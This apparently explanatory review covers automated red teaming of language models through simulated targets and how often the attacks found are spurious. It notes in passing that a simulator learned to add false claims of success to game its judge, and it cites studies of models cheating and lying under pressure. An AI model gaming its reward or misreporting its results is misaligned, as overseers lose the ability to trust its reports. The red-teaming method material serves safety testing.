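# Searching for attacks on a simulated target model, and how often they exploit the simulator's errors

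## Red teaming, simulated targets and model-based planning

Automated red teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. The name comes from the military and security practice of appointing a "red team" to play the adversary and find weaknesses before a real adversary does. A language model might misbehave by giving out dangerous instructions, obeying a command hidden in a web page, or telling users whatever pleases them. At first people did most of this testing by hand. In 2022 Perez and colleagues had one language model write test prompts for another and used a classifier to flag the failing replies. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) calls using one model to attack another the standard approach today. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its automated attacker with computation on the scale of some of the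 company's largest runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Most of these systems search for attacks on a live model. A red team could instead train an imitation of the model it wants to test, search for attacks on the imitation, and try only the most promising ones on the original. That would be cheaper, and sometimes it is the only option. But no imitation is perfect, so some attacks will succeed only because the imitation differs from the original.

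### The four roles

The target is the real model whose weaknesses the red team wants to find. The planner chooses what to send next, and is either a search procedure or another language model trained as an attacker. The judge is the model or rule that scores a reply for the unwanted behaviour. The simulator is a learned stand-in that predicts how the target will reply, or only whether an attack on it will succeed. A simulator that is a complete language model used in the target's place is called a substitute model.

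Papers differ in how the judge scores a reply. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that returns 1 if the reply shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses the probability, between 0 and 1, that a safety classifier gives to the label "unsafe". *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to grade replies from 1 to 5 and counts only a 5 as a success. The paper also compares GPT-4o's grades with those of three human annotators on 132 exchanges and reports substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The judge therefore makes mistakes even without a simulator, and a red team has to distinguish these from the simulator's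 errors.

Using a simulator adds a step called replay, which means sending an attack found in simulation to the real target. An attack that triggers a fault there has exposed a real weakness, and one that works only on the simulator is a spurious attack.

### A conversation as a decision process

Many attacks take several messages. Researchers describe them with the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for choosing a series of actions whose effects build on one another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines such a process as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's way of choosing actions is called its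 policy. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

Jao and Lampinen, Belaire and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all fit red teaming into this frame in nearly the same way. The state is the conversation so far. The action is the attacker's next message, the transition is the target's reply, and the reward is the judge's score. The transition is a matter of probability because language models sample their replies. As Belaire and colleagues write it out, the probability of a whole reply v to message a in conversation s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), each one conditional on everything before it:

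T = P(v₁ | s, a) × P(v₂ | s, a, v₁) × P(v₃ | s, a, v₁, v₂) × …

As a harmless example, a red team might want to know whether it can coax a target into flattery. The judge scores each reply from 0 (honest) to 1 (shameless flattery); the scores here are invented. The conversation starts empty. The planner's first message shares a clumsy poem and asks for an opinion. The target answers with kind but honest criticism, and the judge gives it 0.1. That exchange is now the state. The planner, still posing as the poet, then mentions that the poem is a present for a grandmother's birthday tomorrow. The target now calls the poem a masterpiece, and the judge gives it 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value Jao and Lampinen use, the conversation's total discounted score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

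A blunter plan asks for praise outright. The first reply contains a polite compliment and scores 0.4, but the blunt opening makes the second reply cooler, so it scores only 0.2. The total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. A planner that looked only one message ahead would choose this opening and miss the better attack, which is the reason to treat the conversation as a sequence.

The reward differs between systems. Guo and colleagues give a conversation a reward of 1 if any reply scores above 0.5 on a harmfulness classifier, and 0 otherwise, while Jao and Lampinen report the highest score reached at any point. The patient plan wins by either measure. Belaire and colleagues subtract the harmfulness of the attacker's own message from that of the reply, so that the attacker gets no reward just for being offensive. They also say the problem is hard because success may come only at the end of a long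 conversation, which leaves the planner with little to learn from along the way, and because the number of possible conversations has no limit.

Using a simulator changes the transition, because the simulator now produces the reply instead of the target. The planner sends the remark about the grandmother, the simulator returns the gushing reply, and the judge scores it 0.8. When the same message is replayed on the target, the target might repeat its criticism more gently and score 0.1. If the planner had written a third message, it would have been responding to a reply the target never gave.

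### Most systems query a live model

Guo and colleagues' system, DialTree, runs a typical search of this kind. At every turn, the attacker writes four candidate messages in each branch. The system sends each message to a live model and uses a classifier to check whether the reply shows that the attack has succeeded. If it has not, the branch continues, up to five turns. Without pruning, the tree would need 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 replies for a single goal, so the system discards malformed and off-topic branches and limits how many it keeps after each turn. It then trains the attacker on the finished conversations.

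Guo and colleagues trained the attacker against one small live model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and then tested it on twelve other models, several of them far larger. It succeeded in 81.5% of cases on average. The small model had served as something like a substitute for those twelve, but the attacker could still read each new target's replies and adapt to them over five turns. The 81.5% therefore measures how well the attacker's skill carries over to new models, not how often an attack written in advance would still work when replayed against them.

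GPT-Red interacts with its target even more directly. The attacker writes a draft attack to a file and submits it through a tool, which it can do a limited number of times. The tool returns the target's actions and the judges' feedback, often with the probabilities the target gave to its tokens, and the attacker revises the draft. Wallace and colleagues tested this procedure with an untrained attacker. It succeeded more often when it revised its drafts than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased. The search therefore learns much of what it uses from the target's replies, and a simulator that replaces the target would have to supply that information.

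Jailbreak-Zero is an exception. Its attacker proposes between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts at once. Testing them all on a large or proprietary model is often infeasible, so Hu and colleagues test them on a small open model, Llama-3 8B. They sample five replies to each prompt and keep only the prompts for which the judge marks all five replies as harmful. They report that most of these prompts also work on the intended target.

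### Why simulate the target

The plainest reason to search on a simulator is that testing the real target takes a lot of computation. A full evaluation in *Jailbreak-Zero* covers 14 categories of harm in 8 languages, with 10,000 prompts for each combination. At five replies per prompt, that comes to 5.6 million replies. Smaller studies also need many replies. One audit by Jao and Lampinen's method takes 96 replies from the target, and their comparison ran 180 audits for every search method on every model, or about 17,000 replies each time. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that the runs comparing its method with an earlier one took 10 to 12 hours, with separate language models as attacker, target and judge. How much computation a simulator saves depends on its type. A substitute model still has to write every reply, and a judge still has to read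 it, so the saving comes only from the substitute's smaller size. A simulator that predicts the judge's score directly from the message skips both steps, but it gives the planner less information.

Query limits can constrain even a well-funded red team. Companies that sell access to a model may set quotas, and they may block a customer whose messages keep setting off safety alarms, as a red team's messages do. Guo and colleagues capped their queries during testing for this reason, and also switched off the tree search.

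Some attack methods need a model's gradient as well as its replies. The gradient is calculated from the model's internal weights and shows how a small change to the input would shift the output, so an attacker can use it to improve a prompt step by step instead of guessing. Commercial models do not normally expose their weights. Wallace and colleagues note that older optimisation attacks often require this "white-box" access and large numbers of queries. A red team can get both from a simulator it owns, though the gradient is the simulator's rather than the target's.

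A successful attack may also be too rare to show up in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models answer billions a day. They found that many individual queries had a probability above zero but below 1% of producing the unwanted behaviour in a sampled reply. If the probability is one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 replies to that query for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. To estimate such risks, they extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test set. For misuse, their forecasts at a hundred times the scale came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried a similar forecast on toxic prompts from real conversations, and it under-predicted the worst score for all eleven models.

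A simulator that takes little compute to run would let a red team find rare failures by brute-force sampling. It would also let them do so safely, since deliberately provoking severe failures in a real system can be dangerous, though I would not rely too heavily on this argument.

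## Red teaming, simulated targets and model-based planning

Automated red teaming is the use of software to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. The name comes from the military and security practice of appointing a "red team" to play the adversary and find weaknesses before a real one does. A language model might misbehave by giving out dangerous instructions, obeying a command hidden in a web page, or telling users whatever pleases them. At first people did most of this testing by hand. In 2022 Perez and colleagues had one language model write test prompts for another and used a classifier to flag the failing replies. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) calls pitting one model against another the standard approach today. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its automated attacker with computation on the scale of some of the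 company's largest runs of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

Most of these systems search for attacks by querying the live target model. A red team could instead train an imitation of the target, search for attacks on the imitation, and try only the best ones on the target. This would be cheaper, and sometimes it is the only option. But the imitation will have errors, and some attacks will work on it only because of them.

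### The four roles

The target is the real model whose weaknesses the red team wants to find. The planner is the search procedure, or the language model trained as an attacker, that chooses the next input to send. The judge is the model or rule that scores a reply for the unwanted behaviour. The simulator is a learned model that predicts how the target will reply, or only whether an attack on it will succeed. A substitute model is a simulator that is a complete language model and takes the target's place in the search.

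Judges score replies in different ways. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, define the judge as a function that returns 1 if the reply shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, use the probability that a safety classifier gives to the label "unsafe". Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, had GPT-4o grade replies from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. They also compared its grades with those of three human annotators on 132 exchanges and found substantial but incomplete agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The judge therefore makes mistakes even when there is no simulator, and a red team that uses one has to distinguish the judge's errors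 from the simulator's.

Using a simulator adds a step called replay, which means sending an attack found in simulation to the real target. An attack that triggers a fault there has exposed a real weakness, while one that succeeds only on the simulator is spurious.

### A conversation as a decision process

Many attacks take several messages. Researchers describe them with the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for choosing a series of actions whose effects build on one another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines such a process as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent chooses actions by a rule called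 its policy, and it aims to maximize the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

Jao and Lampinen fit red teaming into this frame directly. The state is the conversation so far. The action is the attacker's next message, the transition is the target's reply, and the reward is the judge's score. The transition is a matter of probability because language models sample their replies. As Belaire and colleagues write it out, the probability of a whole reply v to message a in conversation s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), each one conditional on everything before it:

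T = P(v₁ | s, a) × P(v₂ | s, a, v₁) × P(v₃ | s, a, v₁, v₂) × …

In a harmless example, a red team wants to know whether it can coax a target into flattery. A judge scores each reply from 0 (honest) to 1 (shameless flattery), and the scores here are invented. The state is the conversation so far, which starts empty. Posing as a poet, the planner shares a clumsy poem and asks for an opinion. The target answers with kind but honest criticism, which the judge scores 0.1. The planner then mentions that the poem is a present for a grandmother's birthday tomorrow. The target now calls the poem a masterpiece, and the judge scores this reply 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the conversation's value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

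A blunter plan asks for praise outright. The first reply contains a polite compliment and scores 0.4, but the bluntness makes the second reply cooler, so it scores only 0.2, for a total of 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. We treat the conversation as a sequence because a planner that looked only one message ahead would choose the blunt opening and miss the better attack.

The reward differs between systems. Guo and colleagues give a conversation a reward of 1 if any reply scores above 0.5 on a harmfulness classifier, and 0 otherwise, while Jao and Lampinen report the highest score in the conversation. The patient plan scores higher by either measure. Belaire and colleagues subtract the harmfulness of the attacker's own message from that of the reply, so that the attacker is not rewarded merely for being offensive. They also note that the problem is hard because success may come only at the end of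 a long conversation, which leaves the planner little to learn from along the way, and because the number of possible conversations is unlimited.

Using a simulator changes the transition, because the simulator now replies in place of the target. The planner sends it the remark about the grandmother, the simulator produces the gushing reply, and the judge scores that reply 0.8. When the same message is replayed on the real target, the target might instead repeat its criticism more gently and score 0.1. If the planner had written a third message, it would have been responding to something the target never said.

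### Most systems query a live model

Guo and colleagues' DialTree is a typical search of this kind. At each turn, the attacker writes four candidate messages for each open branch. The system sends each message to a live model, and a classifier checks whether the attack has succeeded. If it has not, the branch continues, up to five turns. Without pruning, this would require 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 replies per goal, so the system discards malformed and off-topic branches and caps the number that survive each turn. It then uses the finished conversations to train the attacker.

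The live model during that training was always Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model. Guo and colleagues then tested the trained attacker on twelve other models, several far larger, and it succeeded in 81.5% of cases on average. The small model had served as something like a substitute for those twelve, but the attacker could still read each new target's replies and adapt to them over five turns. The 81.5% therefore measures how well the attacker's skill transfers to new models, not how often an attack written in advance would still work when replayed on them.

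GPT-Red depends even more clearly on its target's answers. The attacker writes a draft attack to a file and submits it through a tool. The tool returns the target's actions and the judges' feedback, often with the probabilities the target gave to its tokens, and the attacker revises the draft, within a limited number of queries. Wallace and colleagues compared this procedure with the same number of independent attempts, using an attacker without GPT-Red's training for both. The attacker succeeded more often when it revised its drafts, especially when it had many queries. Much of the information that guides the search therefore comes from the target's replies, and anyone who replaces the target with a simulator relies on the simulator for that information.

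Jailbreak-Zero is an exception. Its attacker proposes between 1,000 and 10,000 prompts at once, and testing them all on a large or proprietary model is often infeasible. Hu and colleagues therefore test them on a small open model, such as Llama-3 8B. They sample five replies to each prompt and keep the prompt only if the judge marks all five as harmful. They report that most of the successful attacks also work on the intended target.

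### Why simulate the target

The plainest reason to search on a simulated target is to reduce the computation that testing the real one takes. The full evaluation that Hu and colleagues propose covers 14 categories of harm in 8 languages, with 10,000 prompts for each combination and five replies per prompt, or 5.6 million replies in total. Smaller studies also need many replies. One audit by Jao and Lampinen's method takes 96 replies from the target, and they ran 180 audits for each search method on each model, which is about 17,000 replies each time. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that the runs comparing its method with an earlier one took 10 to 12 hours, with separate language models as attacker, target and judge. The amount of computation saved depends on the kind of simulator. A substitute model still has to write every reply, and a judge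 still has to read it, so the saving comes only from the substitute's smaller size. A simulator that predicts the judge's score directly from the message skips both steps, but it gives the planner less information.

Even a well-funded red team can face query limits. Companies that sell access to a model may set quotas, and they may block customers whose messages repeatedly trigger safety alarms, as a red team's messages do. Guo and colleagues capped their queries during testing to reflect these constraints, and also switched off the tree search.

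Some attack methods need the model's gradient as well as its replies. The gradient is calculated from the model's internal weights and shows how a small change to the input would shift the output, so an attacker can use it to improve a prompt step by step with far less guesswork. Commercial models do not normally expose their weights. Wallace and colleagues note that the older optimisation attacks often require this "white-box" access as well as large numbers of queries. A simulator that the red team owns can provide both, though its gradient may differ from the target's.

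An attack may also succeed too rarely for a test to catch it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They measured the probability that a sampled reply to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour, and for many queries it was above zero but below 1%. If it is one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 replies to that query for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues deal with this by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test set. When they forecast misuse at a hundred times the scale, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports an extrapolation on toxic prompts that under-predicted the worst score for all eleven models tested.

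A simulator that needs little compute would let a red team search for rare failures by brute force. It would also keep those failures away from any real system, which matters when the behaviour is severe. But a simulator learns from the target's past replies, and a target that seldom fails provides few failures to learn from. The simulator is therefore likely to be least accurate on the failures the red team most wants to find.

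Finally, the target may not be available yet, as when a developer wants a stock of attacks ready before a new model has finished training. Jao and Lampinen fitted the scoring rule that guides their search on audits of an older, smaller model, but they still ran the search itself on the new one. A simulator built entirely from a predecessor would be wrong wherever the new model differs from it.

### Learning a model and planning inside it

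Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same problem earlier. A robot cannot safely fall over millions of times, as Bista (2026) notes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and a network controller cannot overload a working network on purpose. Researchers address this with model-based reinforcement learning. The agent acts in the real environment, records what happens, and uses the records to learn a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. It plans or practises inside the model, then takes the improved policy back to the real environment and gathers new records. The classic template is Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1990. One real step can support many simulated ones, but if the model predicts a step wrongly, the agent will rehearse the mistake many times.

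*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes a recent case in which Li, Krause and Hutter trained a model on the body-sensor readings of a four-legged robot, then used it as a simulator for learning a policy. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) sorts such methods into four families, and a counterpart to each is easy to find in red teaming. Planning methods search inside the model for a good series of actions, as a red team might search a simulator for a good series of messages. Dyna-style methods use the model to produce practice data for a separate learner, which in red teaming would be an attacker trained on simulated conversations. Analytic-gradient methods improve the policy by passing gradients back through the model. Value-expansion methods use simulated steps to better estimate how promising a state is, which would help a red team choose which conversation to continue.

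Levine and colleagues mainly study offline reinforcement learning, a stricter setting in which the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot return to the environment until it has finished learning. A red team that has used up its query quota is in the same position. Most red teams can still test attacks on their target. Because the target is software, they can return a conversation to an earlier turn in a test environment and try a different message, and a failed attack does no damage. Replaying an attack takes a few queries, so even a simulator that is often wrong might be useful if it narrows thousands of candidates to a few dozen that the team has enough queries to check.

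Bista describes this trade-off as exchanging "real-environment cost for model-bias risk". An optimiser tends to select plans that look good only because the model is wrong, a problem called model exploitation, so the risk is greater than the model's average error would suggest. There are three standard remedies. The first is an ensemble, a set of separately trained models; if they disagree about a prediction, it may be unreliable. The second is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers a plan's simulated score wherever the model is likely to be wrong. The third is to use short rollouts, which are sequences of only a few simulated steps starting from situations that really occurred, so that errors have fewer steps in which to build up.

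For red teaming, the natural measure of the damage from simulator errors is the spurious rate, the share of attacks successful on the simulator that fail when replayed on the target. If a planner finds 200 attacks that succeed on the simulator and 150 of them fail on the target, the rate is 75%. A developer who took all 200 at face value would think the target far weaker than it is, and might train it against faults it does not have. The usefulness of simulation for finding weaknesses therefore depends largely on how many of the attacks it finds also work on the target.

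## How a simulator of a language model is built and where it errs

A red team can build a simulator in four ways. They differ mainly in how much data they need from the target and what the simulator returns to the planner, and each produces different errors.

### Four kinds of simulator

The easiest option is an unrelated substitute model, which is another language model used unchanged. It reads the conversation so far and the attacker's new message, then generates a reply for the judge to score. Building it requires no queries to the target, so its replies resemble the target's only as much as the two models happen to be alike.

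Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how similarly 20 open models represent prompts internally. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, the other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score for two models is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. It rarely exceeded 0.5. An outside red team cannot calculate this score for a commercial target because it requires access to the internals of both models.

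Distillation brings a substitute closer to the target. The red team sends prompts to the target, records the replies, and trains the substitute to reproduce them. The inputs and outputs stay the same as before. If the target answered message a in conversation s with the tokens v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, the usual loss for that reply is

L(θ) = −log P_θ(v₁ | s, a) − log P_θ(v₂ | s, a, v₁) − log P_θ(v₃ | s, a, v₁, v₂) − …

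where θ stands for the substitute's weights and P_θ for the probabilities it gives. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over all the recorded replies. Suppose the target meets the clumsy poem with criticism nine times in ten and with gushing praise once, and treat each reply as a single token. A substitute with exactly those proportions has an average loss of 0.33. One that expects praise only 1% of the time has a loss of 0.47, so training pushes it towards the right proportions. But the average covers only the prompts in the training set, and nothing in the loss directly corrects the replies to any other prompt.

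Angell and colleagues trained their student models on a target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never sent the target a harmful request, since a real attacker might want to avoid attention. Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often, so they mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student had generated before fine-tuning. Similarity between student and target rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair that gained most. Attacks found on the distilled students also transferred better to the targets. Distilling a model into a smaller one from the same family changed almost nothing, perhaps because the two already shared so much training data.

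An early version of the idea simulated image classifiers. Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, trained a network called the Simulator on records of attacks against many classifiers. A classifier gives each image a list of raw scores, or logits, one for each category. The attack queried images in pairs, so the loss added up the squared errors for both members of each of n pairs:

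L = (1/n) Σ (p̂ᵢ,₁ − pᵢ,₁)² + (1/n) Σ (p̂ᵢ,₂ − pᵢ,₂)²

Here p̂ is the Simulator's list of logits and p is the classifier's. Ma and colleagues trained the Simulator with meta-learning so that it could adapt quickly to a new classifier. They fitted it to the early queries of an attack, then used its errors on the later queries to correct its starting weights. To attack a classifier that wasn't used in training, they sent the first queries to the real target, tuned the Simulator on the answers, and then sent the target only an occasional query to keep the Simulator up to date. Language models are harder to copy this way because providers often return only sampled text, which contains much less information than a full list of scores. A developer testing its own model can match the probabilities directly.

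The third option is a model that predicts the target's next reply from the conversation, the attacker's message and often a description of the target. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey such predictors under the name "text world models", which cover web pages, program output and users' replies. The same loss can train a predictor or a distilled substitute, but the substitute simply answers, whereas the predictor can read about the target and reason before it writes. A predictor may also need no training. In the set-up of *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a model interviews a fresh copy of another model for as long as it chooses, then has to pass as that model while a further copy of it asks questions. An interview may be enough to pick up tone and habits, but I doubt it would reveal many rare failures.

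The last kind of simulator takes in a message and outputs only the probability that the attack will succeed. *PredictaBoard* (2025) calls such a predictor an assessor and notes its use for finding vulnerabilities at scale. An assessor can be much smaller than the target. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites work in which a small language model learned to predict a larger one's success on individual questions. Some red teams instead use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, and *AutoODD* (2025) describes systems that search for varied attack prompts this way. A developer with access to the target's internal state can also use small classifiers that read it. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that such classifiers can warn of a refusal or a successful jailbreak before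 the model generates any output, though they do worse when the output is long.

Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, tested an outcome predictor on attacks. This kind of predictor can rank opening messages but cannot simulate a conversation. Zhang and colleagues wrote 75 variants of each of 80 harmful requests and sent every variant to the target 20 times, which makes 120,000 replies per target. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two variants of the same request would succeed more often. On requests it had not seen, it was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the target, compared with 50% for random guessing. It was right 79% to 91% of the time when predicting which variant would more often avoid a flat refusal. These figures slightly overstate the predictor's accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues left out pairs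 whose success rates differed by less than 0.2, and all the variants came from one method of attack.

### How text simulators are now trained

The most thorough recent recipe is in the Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The model it describes simulates the places where AI agents work, among them command lines, search engines and phones, rather than other chatbots. But the task has the same form. The simulator reads a system prompt c (the standing instructions at the start), the observations o and actions a so far, and predicts the next observation:

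ô_{t+1} = f_θ(c, o_{≤t}, a_{≤t})

Here the observation plays the part of the target's reply.

Training used more than 10 million recorded interactions and had three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the next token of these records and of professional texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Many turns in the records echo the request, so the team excluded most of those turns from the loss but kept them as context. The second stage used 7,094 examples to teach the model to reason explicitly about what would happen and then write its prediction. The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples. A language-model judge scored each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and automatic checks supplied a tenth of the reward.

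During this last stage the simulator learned to insert remarks into its predictions saying that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct. These remarks raised its score from the judge without making the simulation any better. The team countered this with the automatic checks and stricter instructions to the judge. A red team that trains its simulator against a judge should expect a similar problem, which would be especially troublesome if the same judge later scored the attacks.

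On 2,170 held-out turns, the larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, up from 54.7 for the model it started from and just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factuality was the weakest of the five dimensions. No model scored above 38 on simulated web search, where the right answer depends on facts outside the conversation. Li and colleagues cite about 99% accuracy for single steps in text games, which have short states and fixed rules. The measures differ, but a chatbot's replies are surely closer to open-ended tasks like web search than to text games. An imperfect simulator can still be useful for training. Search agents that practised in a deliberately difficult simulation scored 50.3% on real search tasks, compared with 45.6% for agents that trained with a live search engine.

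### How well one model predicts another

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models on records of a model's answers, then asked them narrow questions about its answers to new prompts, such as what the second character would be. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same records, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When GPT-4o was the target, it predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

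Binder and colleagues tested whether models can introspect by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. The other model's score matters more here, because a simulator also predicts a model from the outside. The outside model seemed to do poorly at predicting details such as the second character of an answer, but these are quirks of wording. Red teams care more about behaviour such as whether Llama would abandon its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted this correctly 76.5% of the time and Llama itself 74.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Long replies were harder to predict. Even models trained to predict themselves could not beat a simple guess about the sentiment of a review they would write. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) also found models poor at predicting their own responses.

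*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examined how regular a model's behaviour is, using a statistical formula as the predictor instead of another language model. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The formula inferred a single number from some of the answers, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. It ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weak ones. Strong models are therefore regular enough to predict on ordinary decisions, provided that the observer has already seen the target answer related questions about the same case. The study did not include attempts to trick the models.

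*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) comes closer to what a red team needs. It measures how often 12 models misbehaved or succeeded under various conditions in nine evaluations, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. It then compares several ways of predicting which conditions would produce the highest rates, using correlation as the measure, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

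| Basis for the prediction | Mean correlation with the target's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| A separate model's forecast, given the target's record | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| The target's forecast about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The target's forecast about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
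| The target's forecast about itself, given only a description | 0.04 |

On average, running other models as substitutes for the target predicted its behaviour better than asking any model for a forecast, but the results varied widely between tests. Other models' behaviour had a correlation of 0.89 with the target's on cheating, and of −0.09 on one of the two tests of whether agents follow their instructions during long tasks. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that on such agent tests up to 97% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. An unrelated substitute can reproduce the weaknesses that models share, but it will miss much of the behaviour specific to the target.

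Models' forecasts of their own behaviour were also biased. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A red team that prompts a model to simulate itself will probably get a simulator that is harder to attack than the real model.

### Where the errors come from

Replay can detect errors that make the simulator too easy to attack, but not errors that make it too hard to attack. When the simulator is too easy to attack, the planner finds spurious attacks, which fail when replayed on the target. This uses some queries. When it is too hard to attack, the planner never proposes attacks that would have worked, so they are never replayed.

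Training data with few unsafe replies usually makes a simulator too hard to attack. Suppose one recorded conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, and the simulator's loss on those conversations is 5 higher than it should be. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, so training does very little to correct the error. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for training data. Commercial models already resisted most known attacks, so nearly every example would have had the same label, and they needed a method that sometimes succeeded. A distilled substitute, or student, can instead become too easy to attack if fine-tuning on harmless replies erodes its refusals, so Angell and colleagues added refusals to the training mixture. Those refusals came from the student, however, so the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers may still be its own rather than the target's.

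Attack prompts are often unlike anything in the training data, so the simulator has to extrapolate and may overestimate or underestimate their success. A success rate learned on one subject may be badly wrong on another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two topics, one with success rates consistently below 10% and the other above 50%. They trained their predictor to compare variants of the same request because it could not learn a single scale for all topics. Some skills do carry over between areas. When the Qwen team ran reinforcement learning on command-line records alone, scores in three other areas rose by 5 to 12 points. But those were ordinary interactions, while a planner deliberately looks for unusual ones.

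Besides the language model, a deployed chatbot may have hidden instructions that its developer puts before every conversation and separate filters that block dangerous messages or replies. A simulator without the filters is too easy to attack, because it lets through attacks that the full system would stop. Leaving out the hidden instructions can make the simulator either easier or harder to attack than the real system. For example, an instruction to refuse medical questions makes the real system stricter, while an instruction to play a character may give it weaknesses that the simulator lacks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a comparable problem, in which the simulation became less faithful when the model got too little detail about the environment's starting state. Training the simulator on the deployed system's replies captures some of the effects of the filters and instructions, but only for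 the kinds of message that the red team sent.

A simulator that is less capable than its target can be either too hard or too easy to attack. It may be too hard because it does not understand an elaborate request that the target would follow, or because it complies with an answer so bad that the judge does not count it as harmful. It may be too easy because a crude trick works on it that would fail on the target. Research on predicting people's answers to questions suggests that small models are risky simulators. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 language models on this task, using a scale where 0 is the score for assuming that every answer is equally likely and 100 is a perfect match. The best model scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

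Even a simulator that matches the target exactly can mislead the planner, because replies vary at random. Suppose an attack works on 30% of replies from both the simulator and the target. If the planner sees it succeed once on the simulator and then tries it once on the target, it will fail 70% of the time. The problem grows when the planner searches many candidates. Of 1,000 messages that each work 1% of the time, about ten will succeed on the first attempt by luck. Judging attacks by single replies therefore makes the simulator look too easy to attack. A simulator that always returns its most likely reply can look too hard to attack, since it may never produce the 30% of replies on which the attack works. Angell and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt for this reason. Models that reason before answering add another source of variation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about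 the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce.

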